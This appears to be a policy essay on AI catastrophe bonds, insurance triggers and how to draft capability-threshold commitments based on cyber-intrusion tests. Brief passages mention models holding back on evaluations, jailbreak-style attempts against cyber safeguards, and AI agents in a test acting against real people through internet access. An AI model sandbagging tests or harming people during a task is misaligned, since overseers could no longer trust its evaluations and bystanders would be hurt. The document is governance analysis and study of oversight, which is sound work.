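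A developer could therefore save money by making its system safer or by disclosing more about it. But the yield in the model depends on what investors believe, so misleading disclosure would also save money until someone exposed it.

The model also shows why letting developers write their own triggers is a problem. Investors are less likely to lose their principal when a trigger is harder to meet, so they should accept a lower yield. Papyshev and colleagues expect the opposite, because auditors would give a weak trigger a poor rating. Investors might well demand a higher yield for a vague trigger, but they have no financial reason to do so for a clear one that will almost never be met. Jamaica had a reason to resist an overly strict trigger in its hurricane bond because it would receive the money. In an AI risk bond, the money goes to the victims, who take no part in the negotiations, so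 a regulator would probably have to set a minimum standard on their behalf.

### Four possible triggers

Reti and Weil discuss the first three triggers in the table and suggest the fourth as a practical compromise.

| Trigger | What releases the money | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court award | A court orders the developer to pay damages | Follows proven harm closely | Slow |
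| Measured event | For example, an AI system gains access to more than a set amount of resources | Fast | Few measurements reliably indicate a catastrophe |
| Industry-wide losses | Losses attributed to AI pass a set total across all developers | Nobody has to decide which developer was responsible | Careful developers share the cost of careless ones' failures |
| Measured event, then court | The event moves the money into escrow, and a court finding of liability releases it | Secures the money early | Victims still wait for the court |

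Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) point out in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that most cases end in a settlement, which is another weakness of a court-award trigger. A developer could prevent a payout by settling if the bond counted only judgments. If the bond counted settlements too, the developer could offer generous ones at the investors' expense.

The escrow design keeps the money available if the bond matures while a case is still in court. But like the pandemic bonds, it pays only if two conditions are both met, so it would pay nothing for a proven harm that the measurement missed. Investors may also dislike having their money tied up for years.

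All four triggers require someone to decide what an AI system did. A reader commenting on Reti and Weil's essay asked what would happen if an AI tricked a person into helping it, or if systems from several companies acted together. Reti and Weil expect trial and error in the market to show which triggers work, but that doesn't answer the reader's question.

### What cyber bonds cover

Cyber catastrophe bonds are the nearest precedent, because people cause the disasters they cover and can change their methods. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance research body, lists ten deals that passed cyber risk to investors between January 2023 and September 2024. Seven had indemnity triggers, two had triggers based on industry-wide losses and one had a parametric trigger.

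In December 2025 the insurer Beazley sponsored a $300 million bond with an indemnity trigger. It covers Beazley's losses from a single cyber event, and Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* gives the terms of its three classes:

| Class | Size | Beazley's losses from one event | Expected loss | Investors' margin | Margin ÷ expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $140 million | $1 billion to $1.4 billion | 0.82% | 7% | 8.5 |
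| B | $100 million | $600 million to $1 billion | 1.31% | 9% | 6.9 |
| C | $60 million | $500 million to $600 million | 2.05% | 10.5% | 5.1 |

If one event cost Beazley $1.2 billion, investors in classes B and C would lose everything and those in class A would lose half, so Beazley would receive 60 + 100 + 70 = $230 million.

Class C has almost the same expected loss as Reti and Weil's bond, and its margin is near the bottom of their range, so Reti and Weil's pricing is realistic if investors trust the expected loss figure of 2 percent. If investors instead charged eight times the expected loss, roughly what they charged for the first cyber bonds, the coupon would be 16 percent and $50 million would buy only about $310 million of cover.

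The terms leave out much of what worries AI safety researchers. An AI-run attack on the power grid is one of Reti and Weil's main examples of a catastrophe, but most cyber insurance policies exclude attacks on critical national infrastructure, according to the Geneva Association, so a bond on an insurer's losses would usually pay nothing for them. The bond also does not cover losses that build up from many small attacks. If criminals used AI for 200 separate attacks that each cost Beazley $5 million, Beazley would lose $1 billion without meeting the trigger. In July 2026 Artemis reported that Man Group, an investment manager, thought cyber bonds' single-event terms and high thresholds should protect investors from the turbulence around Claude Mythos. Those same terms mean the bonds would not pay for the kind of harm that rose in the autumn of 2026, when AI made ordinary attacks more common.

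The parametric deals, called Cumulus Re, protect the reinsurer Hannover Re (a company that insures insurers) against cloud outages. They pay if specified services from a named provider stop working in certain regions for longer than a set period, which was 24 hours in the earlier bonds, according to Artemis. The 2026 version provides $35 million of cover and names Amazon, Microsoft and Google (Araullo, 2026, *Parametrix issues largest Cumulus Re cat bond for cloud risks*). The trigger requires only a measurement of downtime, so nobody has to establish who or what caused the outage. However, the calculation agent, Parametrix, also designed the trigger and sold the bond, so it is less independent than the weather agency whose data is used for a hurricane bond.

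No cyber catastrophe bond appears to have paid out. The first Cumulus Re bond paid nothing in its first year (Insurance Journal's *Hannover Re Renews Cloud Outage Catastrophe Bond, Structured by Parametrix* (2025)). Each of the three big cloud providers had at least one significant outage in an important region in the second half of 2025 (Parametrix's *Cumulus Re cat bond renews 75% larger*), but investors still bought a larger bond the next year. The market is also growing, and in November 2026 Beazley began selling another bond with a target of at least $200 million (Artemis' *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond* (2026)). So investors will buy bonds on disasters that people cause, but nobody has tested how these triggers would work in a disputed case.

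### Has anyone sold an AI bond?

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have issued a catastrophe bond or parametric policy specifically for harm done by AI. The closest new products cover related risks. In August the insurer AIG launched a parametric policy for cloud outages (Willard 2026, *AIG launches parametric cloud outage insurance working with Parametrix*). In November the insurance firm Arbol launched one that protects owners of AI chips if the chips lose resale value, regardless of how they are used (Willard 2026, *Arbol launches parametric insurance for GPU residual value risk*).

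*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report with contributors from insurers and AI companies, still treats bonds on AI catastrophes as an idea for the future. Most AI risk currently falls under ordinary policies that neither mention nor exclude it, though some insurers have begun to add exclusions.

### Could investors price the risk?

According to Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), the main difficulty for both insurance and bonds is that there is no record of past AI disasters. They propose copying an exercise the US Treasury runs for terrorism insurance. Every year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and insurers estimate what it would cost them. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane that explodes over data centers in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. The whole terrorism insurance program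 costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

This would mainly help investors estimate how much a disaster would cost, which is the focus of the terrorism exercise. To price a bond, they also need to know how likely the disaster is. In an earlier paper, Carpenter (2025) combines imagined catastrophes with underwriting more generally, but concedes that the method can't eliminate "deep ambiguity". Reti and Weil's 2 percent is an assumption. At a 12 percent coupon, investors would make no profit on average if the true figure were six times higher, and with no record of losses, they couldn't rule that out.

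Investors also like catastrophe bonds because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market. An AI disaster would probably push down technology shares, so investors would lose money on the bond and on their shares at the same time. Reti and Weil accept this and suggest that a fund could buy AI bonds while betting against technology shares. That could work for a hedge fund, but the bet loses money whenever those shares rise, so the fund would want a higher coupon.

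### Disasters too large to insure

Even $500 million of cover is tiny compared with the disasters that Trout and colleagues consider. It would cover 0.5 percent of a catastrophe with $100 billion in direct damage, and the $5 billion that Reti and Weil hope for would cover 5 percent. Developers couldn't solve this just by buying more, because $100 billion of cover would cost $10 billion a year at a 10 percent coupon, and the global catastrophe bond market was only $42 billion in 2023.

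Trout and colleagues therefore see bonds as one layer among several. AI companies could also form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, and the government could cover the largest losses. They compare this with US nuclear power, where insurers cover about the first $500 million of an accident's costs, the industry covers roughly the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. A similar arrangement for AI could pay for far larger disasters than bonds alone, but it would need a law and years of negotiation.

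No contract would help after AI wiped out humanity because, as Levine (2025) points out in *AI Insurance Is Expensive*, nobody would be left to sue. Another commenter on Reti and Weil's essay objects that there would be "no courts, no measurement, no industry". The essay's partial answer is that the incentive works before any disaster. A developer that improves its safety to get a lower coupon may also make extinction less likely.

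This is true of precautions that help against both kinds of disaster, such as better security for model weights. But investors have no reason to charge for a disaster after which money is worthless. A precaution that reduced only the risk of extinction would therefore lower the coupon only if the people who compile the safety index chose to reward it.

### Harm triggers, capability triggers and prices

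Both proposals mainly use triggers based on harm, while AI companies' safety frameworks use triggers based on capability. A harm trigger avoids many of the problems with capability tests, since nobody has to predict what a model might help someone do. It can also cover dangers that nobody thought to test for. But it is met only after people have been harmed, so a company can't use it to decide when to add safeguards.

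A bond could in principle use a capability trigger instead. For example, it might pay a government to repair vulnerable software as soon as any model completed a simulated cyberattack. The developer couldn't receive the money, or it would profit from building a more dangerous model.

The price of a harm-based bond could still help the people who set capability thresholds. Capability tests mostly inform estimates of the chance that an attack succeeds. A bond's price would also reflect investors' estimates of the number of attacks and the damage they would do, although a change in price wouldn't show which of the three estimates had changed.

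The price alone would be a poor guide to the probability of disaster. A margin of 12 percent would imply an expected loss of 1.4 percent a year if investors charged 8.5 times the expected loss, as in class A of Beazley's bond, but 4.4 percent if they charged 2.7 times, as in Jamaica's hurricane bond. Changes in the price would be more informative. If the margin on otherwise identical bonds rose from 12 to 18 percent after a new AI model came out, and nothing else in the market had changed, investors would seem to think the risk had risen by half.

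Under Reti and Weil's proposal, however, the coupon would follow the safety index, so a higher coupon might reflect only a change in the index. The resale price would be more informative, because a fall would suggest that investors thought the index understated the danger. Reti and Weil add that if the bonds failed to sell at a plausible price, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It might also mean that investors didn't understand the trigger.

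Trout and colleagues doubt that bond prices would be very informative, because AI companies know far more about their models than investors do. They conclude that bonds can't replace standards, underwriting and audits, since someone would still have to assess the risk before selling the bond. Cyber bonds are also rarely traded, so a few trades can move the price. A sudden fall in an AI bond's price would be a good reason to retest a model, but a weak basis for blocking its release.

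## How would one draft a trigger for an AI safety commitment?

A company can write a better trigger by borrowing a method from epidemic finance. Madhav and colleagues want a trigger to be simple, transparent, objective, verifiable and agreed in advance. Their advice also covers government rules for closing schools or releasing stockpiled vaccines, which resemble an AI safety commitment because they trigger an action rather than a payout. Officials who decide beforehand can act faster, and political pressure influences them less once the crisis begins.

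The method starts by defining the event, including what the trigger excludes and what counts as a single event. The attacks of September 11, 2001 led to a long legal fight, with a great deal of insurance money at stake, over whether the two planes that hit the World Trade Center were one attack or two. AI companies have a similar problem deciding what counts as a new model. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) repeated its simulated company attack, The Last Ones, with a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, the success rate doubled. If a policy required tests only for new models, the company might never have tested that version.

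The next step is to choose a measurement, which should track the harm closely, come from an unbiased source, and have a long enough history to show what is normal. Most AI tests have a short history. For dangers that involve human novices, Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer suggests finding out what to measure by having a human expert play a future AI model and advise novices by text message while they work on a harmless project. The messages show where the novices need help, and testers can turn those moments into quick questions for real models.

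Madhav and colleagues also warn against designing a trigger for the most recent disaster. After the break-in at Hugging Face, a company might write a rule about large groups of AI agents and overlook a lone criminal with a cheap model. Designers should list past and imagined events, decide which ones should set off the trigger, and check the draft against all of them. They should repeat the check after each revision, because fixing one failure can cause another.

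### From an acceptable risk to a threshold

Under US aviation rules, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies also start from an acceptable level of risk. The companies would then model how an AI system's ability leads to harm and find the level of ability at which the risk becomes too high.

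Here is a made-up example. A government will accept at most 100 extra takeovers of small companies' networks a year. It assumes that criminals would use the model to attack 2,000 such networks a year, and that the model would succeed half as often against a real network as in the simulation:

highest acceptable success rate in the test = 100 ÷ (2,000 × 0.5) = 10 percent

If the model would succeed only a tenth as often against a real network, the answer rises to 50 percent. Nobody knows the right figure, so it makes sense to follow Koessler and colleagues' advice that such calculations should inform a capability threshold but not determine it. The calculation is still useful because anyone who disputes the threshold has to name the assumption they disagree with. It also stops a company from deciding what risk is acceptable after seeing the results. But the company would then have a reason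 to underestimate the risk.

### Three thresholds, checked against past results

The table applies three possible thresholds to AISI's results on The Last Ones, whose full attack has 32 steps. The strictest requires the lower end of an exact 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate to exceed 10 percent. The April completion figures also appear in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

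| Model | Completions | Average of at least 16 steps | At least one completion in ten | Lower end of interval above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 0 of 10 | Met | Not met | Not met (0%) |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | 2 of 10 | Met | Met | Not met (3%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 | Met | Met | Not met (7%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Met | Met | Met (26%) |

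Opus 4.6 meets the 16-step threshold although it never finished the attack. If meeting the threshold blocked a release, this would be a false trigger and would probably be expensive. It would cost the company much less if it only had to start preparing. The threshold also has no special connection to harm, since a model could complete the 16 easiest steps and then get stuck.

A threshold of one completion catches both April models, but whether it catches a model that succeeds only occasionally depends heavily on luck.

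The strictest threshold amounts to four completions in ten, because three give a lower end of about 7 percent and four about 12 percent. A model that succeeds only 10 percent of the time would almost never meet it. But the threshold misses GPT-5.5, even with that model's total of 5 completions in 20 after a second round of tests.

More attempts would fix much of this. With 50 attempts, a model needs ten completions to meet the strictest threshold. Suppose a model's real success rate is 30 percent:

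- With 10 attempts, it has a 35 percent chance of meeting the threshold.
- With 50 attempts, it has a 96 percent chance.

The threshold therefore misses capable models mainly because ten attempts are too few, and lowering it is not the only remedy.

Anyone choosing a threshold now already knows these results, so the check is easy to pass. It can identify a bad threshold, but four results are too few to show that a good one will keep working.

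### How early must the warning come?

Safeguards take time to build, so a commitment needs an early threshold that tells the company to start. If progress is steady, the right place for it depends on how long the safeguards take and how quickly models improve:

early threshold = main threshold ÷ 2^(months needed ÷ doubling time in months)

Suppose the main threshold is the ability to do hacking tasks that take an expert 8 hours, and the safeguards take six months to build. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models could do was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it cut this to 4.7 months. The two estimates give different early thresholds:

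- Doubling every 8 months: 8 ÷ 2^(6 ÷ 8) = 4.8 hours
- Doubling every 4.7 months: 8 ÷ 2^(6 ÷ 4.7) = 3.3 hours

If the company had used the first estimate and the second had been right, models would have gone from 4.8 hours to 8 in about three and a half months, and the safeguards would have been two and a half months late. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview then did much better than even the faster trend predicted, so a careful company would set the early threshold lower still.

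The results on The Last Ones lead to a similar conclusion. Opus 4.6 came out 61 days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to finish the attack. If safeguards took four months, a warning at 16 steps, which Opus 4.6 would have triggered, would have come two months too late. A warning at 11 steps, the average for Claude Opus 4.5, would have been just early enough, because that model came out 134 days before Mythos Preview.

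No early threshold can guarantee enough time, because one new model can pass the early and main thresholds together. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies behind the leading developers, addresses this in two ways. Companies first run tests that take little effort, and a model that reaches any of their thresholds must go through much more thorough ones. Before training a leading model further, a company must also argue that the next round won't take the model past a dangerous threshold for which the company has no safeguards, and an outside organization must approve the argument.

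One AI company's result is also a good reason for the others to start preparing, since competing models can come out close together. GPT-5.5 came out only about two weeks after Mythos Preview. Similarly, Madhav and colleagues discuss sending money to a country before an outbreak reaches it from a neighbor. This is politically difficult while the neighbor is still short of funds, but AI companies don't face that difficulty.

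An early threshold can also affect budgets. METR's policy director, Painter (2025), says in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that companies hire more security and safety staff once they see that this work could delay their next model.

### An illustrative commitment

The ten clauses below illustrate how a company might draft a commitment on autonomous network intrusion. The numbers are starting points for debate, and the reason for each clause follows it.

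> 1. This commitment covers every model the company trains that can take over a small company's network without human help after getting initial access. It includes unreleased models and new versions of released ones.

This wording settles the question that the two versions of Mythos Preview raise. It also excludes phishing, advice to human hackers and attacks on well-defended networks. The company should state these exclusions publicly to avoid a dispute like the one after Hurricane Beryl. Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments suit single catastrophes better than harm that builds up from many small incidents, so phishing may need another kind of rule.

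> 2. The test is The Last Ones, with 100 million tokens per attempt, a published set of tools, no internet access and the model's safeguards switched off. The tester restores the network to its original state before each attempt.

The safeguards are off because someone who stole the model could remove them. The network is restored between attempts so that a later attempt doesn't succeed because of an earlier one. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that took advantage of the progress a different model had already made against the same target.

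> 3. The tester makes ten attempts. If the model completes any of them or averages at least 16 steps, the tester makes 40 more. All attempts count, and the tester repeats any that a technical fault interrupts.

The test is short unless a model comes close to the trigger. Opus 4.6 would have needed the extra 40 attempts. The rule about interruptions matters because GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on AISI's harder network, Zero Energy, counts only the 11 runs that finished. A company that could choose which interrupted attempts to ignore could influence the result.

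> 4. A government institute runs the test and publishes the number of completions, the average number of steps and whether the test was hard enough to find the model's limits. The company can't block publication.

Painter complains that a safety report can describe interesting tests without showing what a model is unable to do. To show that, testers have to keep making the tasks harder until the model starts to fail. METR's template also gives an outside organization a part in the final decision about which abilities the company has ruled out.

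> 5. The company submits each model before using it widely in its own work. It submits the model again after a fourfold increase in effective training compute, and at least every three months. The institute reports within four weeks, and the company doesn't release the model before then.

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods. The fourfold rule comes from METR's template, which requires a new round of tests at least every six months. Six months is too long for hacking ability. If the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows 2.4-fold in six months and 1.6-fold in three. The template also gives a company four weeks to confirm that its security is good enough. If the company can't, it must stop developing more capable models.

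> 6. The company's duties depend on the result, as follows.

| Result | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Average of at least 11 steps | Start building the safeguards in the next row and warn the national cybersecurity agency |
| At least one completion | Release the model only with filters and monitoring that outside testers have failed to defeat |
| At least ten completions in 50 attempts | Also limit access to vetted users and protect the weights against organized criminals |

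Because each result adds only some duties, a mistake near a threshold does less damage, as with a sliding insurance payout. The second row requires outside testers to try hard because a good refusal rate can be misleading. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of tests that tried to get around its cyber safeguards, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every new try had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, an attacker who tried ten times would have a good chance of getting through:

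1 − 0.915¹⁰ = 0.59, or 59 percent

> 7. If the institute finds signs that the model held back, or can't complete enough valid attempts, the duties in the next row apply until a new test settles the matter.

This puts the burden of proof on the company, but only one row at a time, so a suspicion about a weak model would lead to preparation rather than a ban on public access.

> 8. If the institute can't run the test, a second tester named in advance runs an agreed substitute test. If neither reports within four weeks, the same duties apply as after one completion.

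Tests can become unavailable. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after AI agents used their internet access to act against real people. AISI reported the incident in August and could not resume most of its testing until around October 1. Without a fallback, a company would have had to choose between waiting indefinitely and releasing an untested model.

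> 9. The institute reviews the test every six months and starts building a harder one once any model completes half its attempts. A harder test can add thresholds but can't remove existing ones.

> 10. Changes need the consent of an independent body and take effect 60 days after publication. A looser threshold doesn't apply to any model the company has already started training.

METR's template is weaker on this point because the company publishes changes only on the day it adopts them, though a committee approves them two weeks earlier. The company could therefore loosen a threshold to suit a finished model before outsiders had a chance to object. Clause 10 has no exception for a company whose rivals already have dangerous models. If the company wanted one, Painter's suggested conditions would be a good start. The company would have to tell the government and the public that the danger is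 now real, and call on the state to intervene.

### When every new model passes

The harder network in clause 9 is difficult to build in time. AISI took five months to design, build and secure its Zero Energy range (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra then solved it in all 12 runs. AISI's chief executive wrote that they had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

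The doubling time gives a rough idea of how ambitious a new test has to be. Suppose it takes five months to build and should remain useful for a year after that. If the length of task that models can do doubles every 4.7 months, it will grow about twelvefold over those 17 months:

2^(17 ÷ 4.7) = 12.3

A test with tasks twice as long as today's models can handle would be out of date almost as soon as it opened.

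RAND recommends tests with active defenders, which would make the next network harder and more realistic. Irregular's tests on real software also leave models more room to improve, since Astra failed most of the medium and hard challenges. But software makers will fix the flaws that models find, so those challenges may not stay the same for long.

On Zero Energy, both Astra models would have met all three thresholds from the earlier table. The existing duties should stay in force, because a model that can take over a weak network is no less dangerous when its rivals can do it too. A catastrophe bond's reset would instead raise the thresholds until models met them as rarely as before. A fourth row, based on the harder test, should cover models that can defeat active defenders.

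The institute could then stop running the old test on the strongest models and assume they pass. The test would still be useful for cheaper models and for models that anyone can download, which criminals used in many of the attacks in the autumn of 2026.

A commitment also needs a way to end. Health authorities usually declare an Ebola outbreak over after 42 days without a new linked case. The best reason to lift a restriction based on hacking ability would be that it no longer protected anyone, because attackers could download an equally capable model. In 2025, downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in AISI's internal tests, and the gap has since narrowed. The independent body in clause 10 should decide when this has happened, since a company would be tempted to declare it early.

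Madhav and colleagues show how reasonable people can disagree about such cases. They imagine a policy that pays after 20 deaths from Nipah virus. An outbreak infects 40 people, and 19 die in the first three weeks. The last patient dies a week later, and the policy pays. Investors may call that a false trigger because the outbreak is over. The country may reply that it still has to pay for the response and watch for new cases. Similarly, a filter that arrives after downloadable models have caught up may seem pointless to the company but still be useful if it delays someone by a few weeks.

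### Where judgment should come in

No network test will catch every threat, because criminals may combine several weak models, or a company may discover an attack method that The Last Ones doesn't include. Painter suggests that as tests saturate, some triggers may have to depend on incident reports or on how people use the models. Someone would then have to judge whether an incident is serious and whether the model caused it.

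Madhav and colleagues describe two ways to include this kind of judgment. The first is a $500 million fund run by Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which relies on World Health Organization assessments but leaves the final decision to a Gavi committee. The fund can respond to almost any disease, though countries may find it hard to predict whether they will get help. The second, more limited way is a reserve with written rules on what it is for and who decides, and perhaps a minimum condition, such as a set number of confirmed deaths. The second is better for an AI commitment because outsiders can check whether the company followed the rules.

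In the illustrative commitment, the company's security chief could apply the duties in any row immediately after, say, two confirmed attacks carried out mostly by the model. The decision would expire after 90 days unless the institute found evidence to support it. The company would have to publish its reasons within a week, leaving out only details that would help attackers.

A company's discretion to waive safeguards needs tighter limits. Suppose a model completes one attempt in 50 because of an obvious mistake in the simulated network. Applying the full safeguards would be a waste, but the company shouldn't excuse its own model. It could ask the institute to repeat the test on a corrected network and keep the safeguards in place until it had the new result. Another 50 attempts would cost little money, so the company would mostly lose time.

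These rules deliberately make it easier to add safeguards than to remove them, which will produce some false triggers. That is reasonable when the safeguards are filters and monitoring, but if the duty were to stop training altogether, a company might set its thresholds so high that no model would meet them. For a duty that expensive, the independent body should decide both when to impose it and when to lift it, with the same deadline and the same requirement to publish its reasons.
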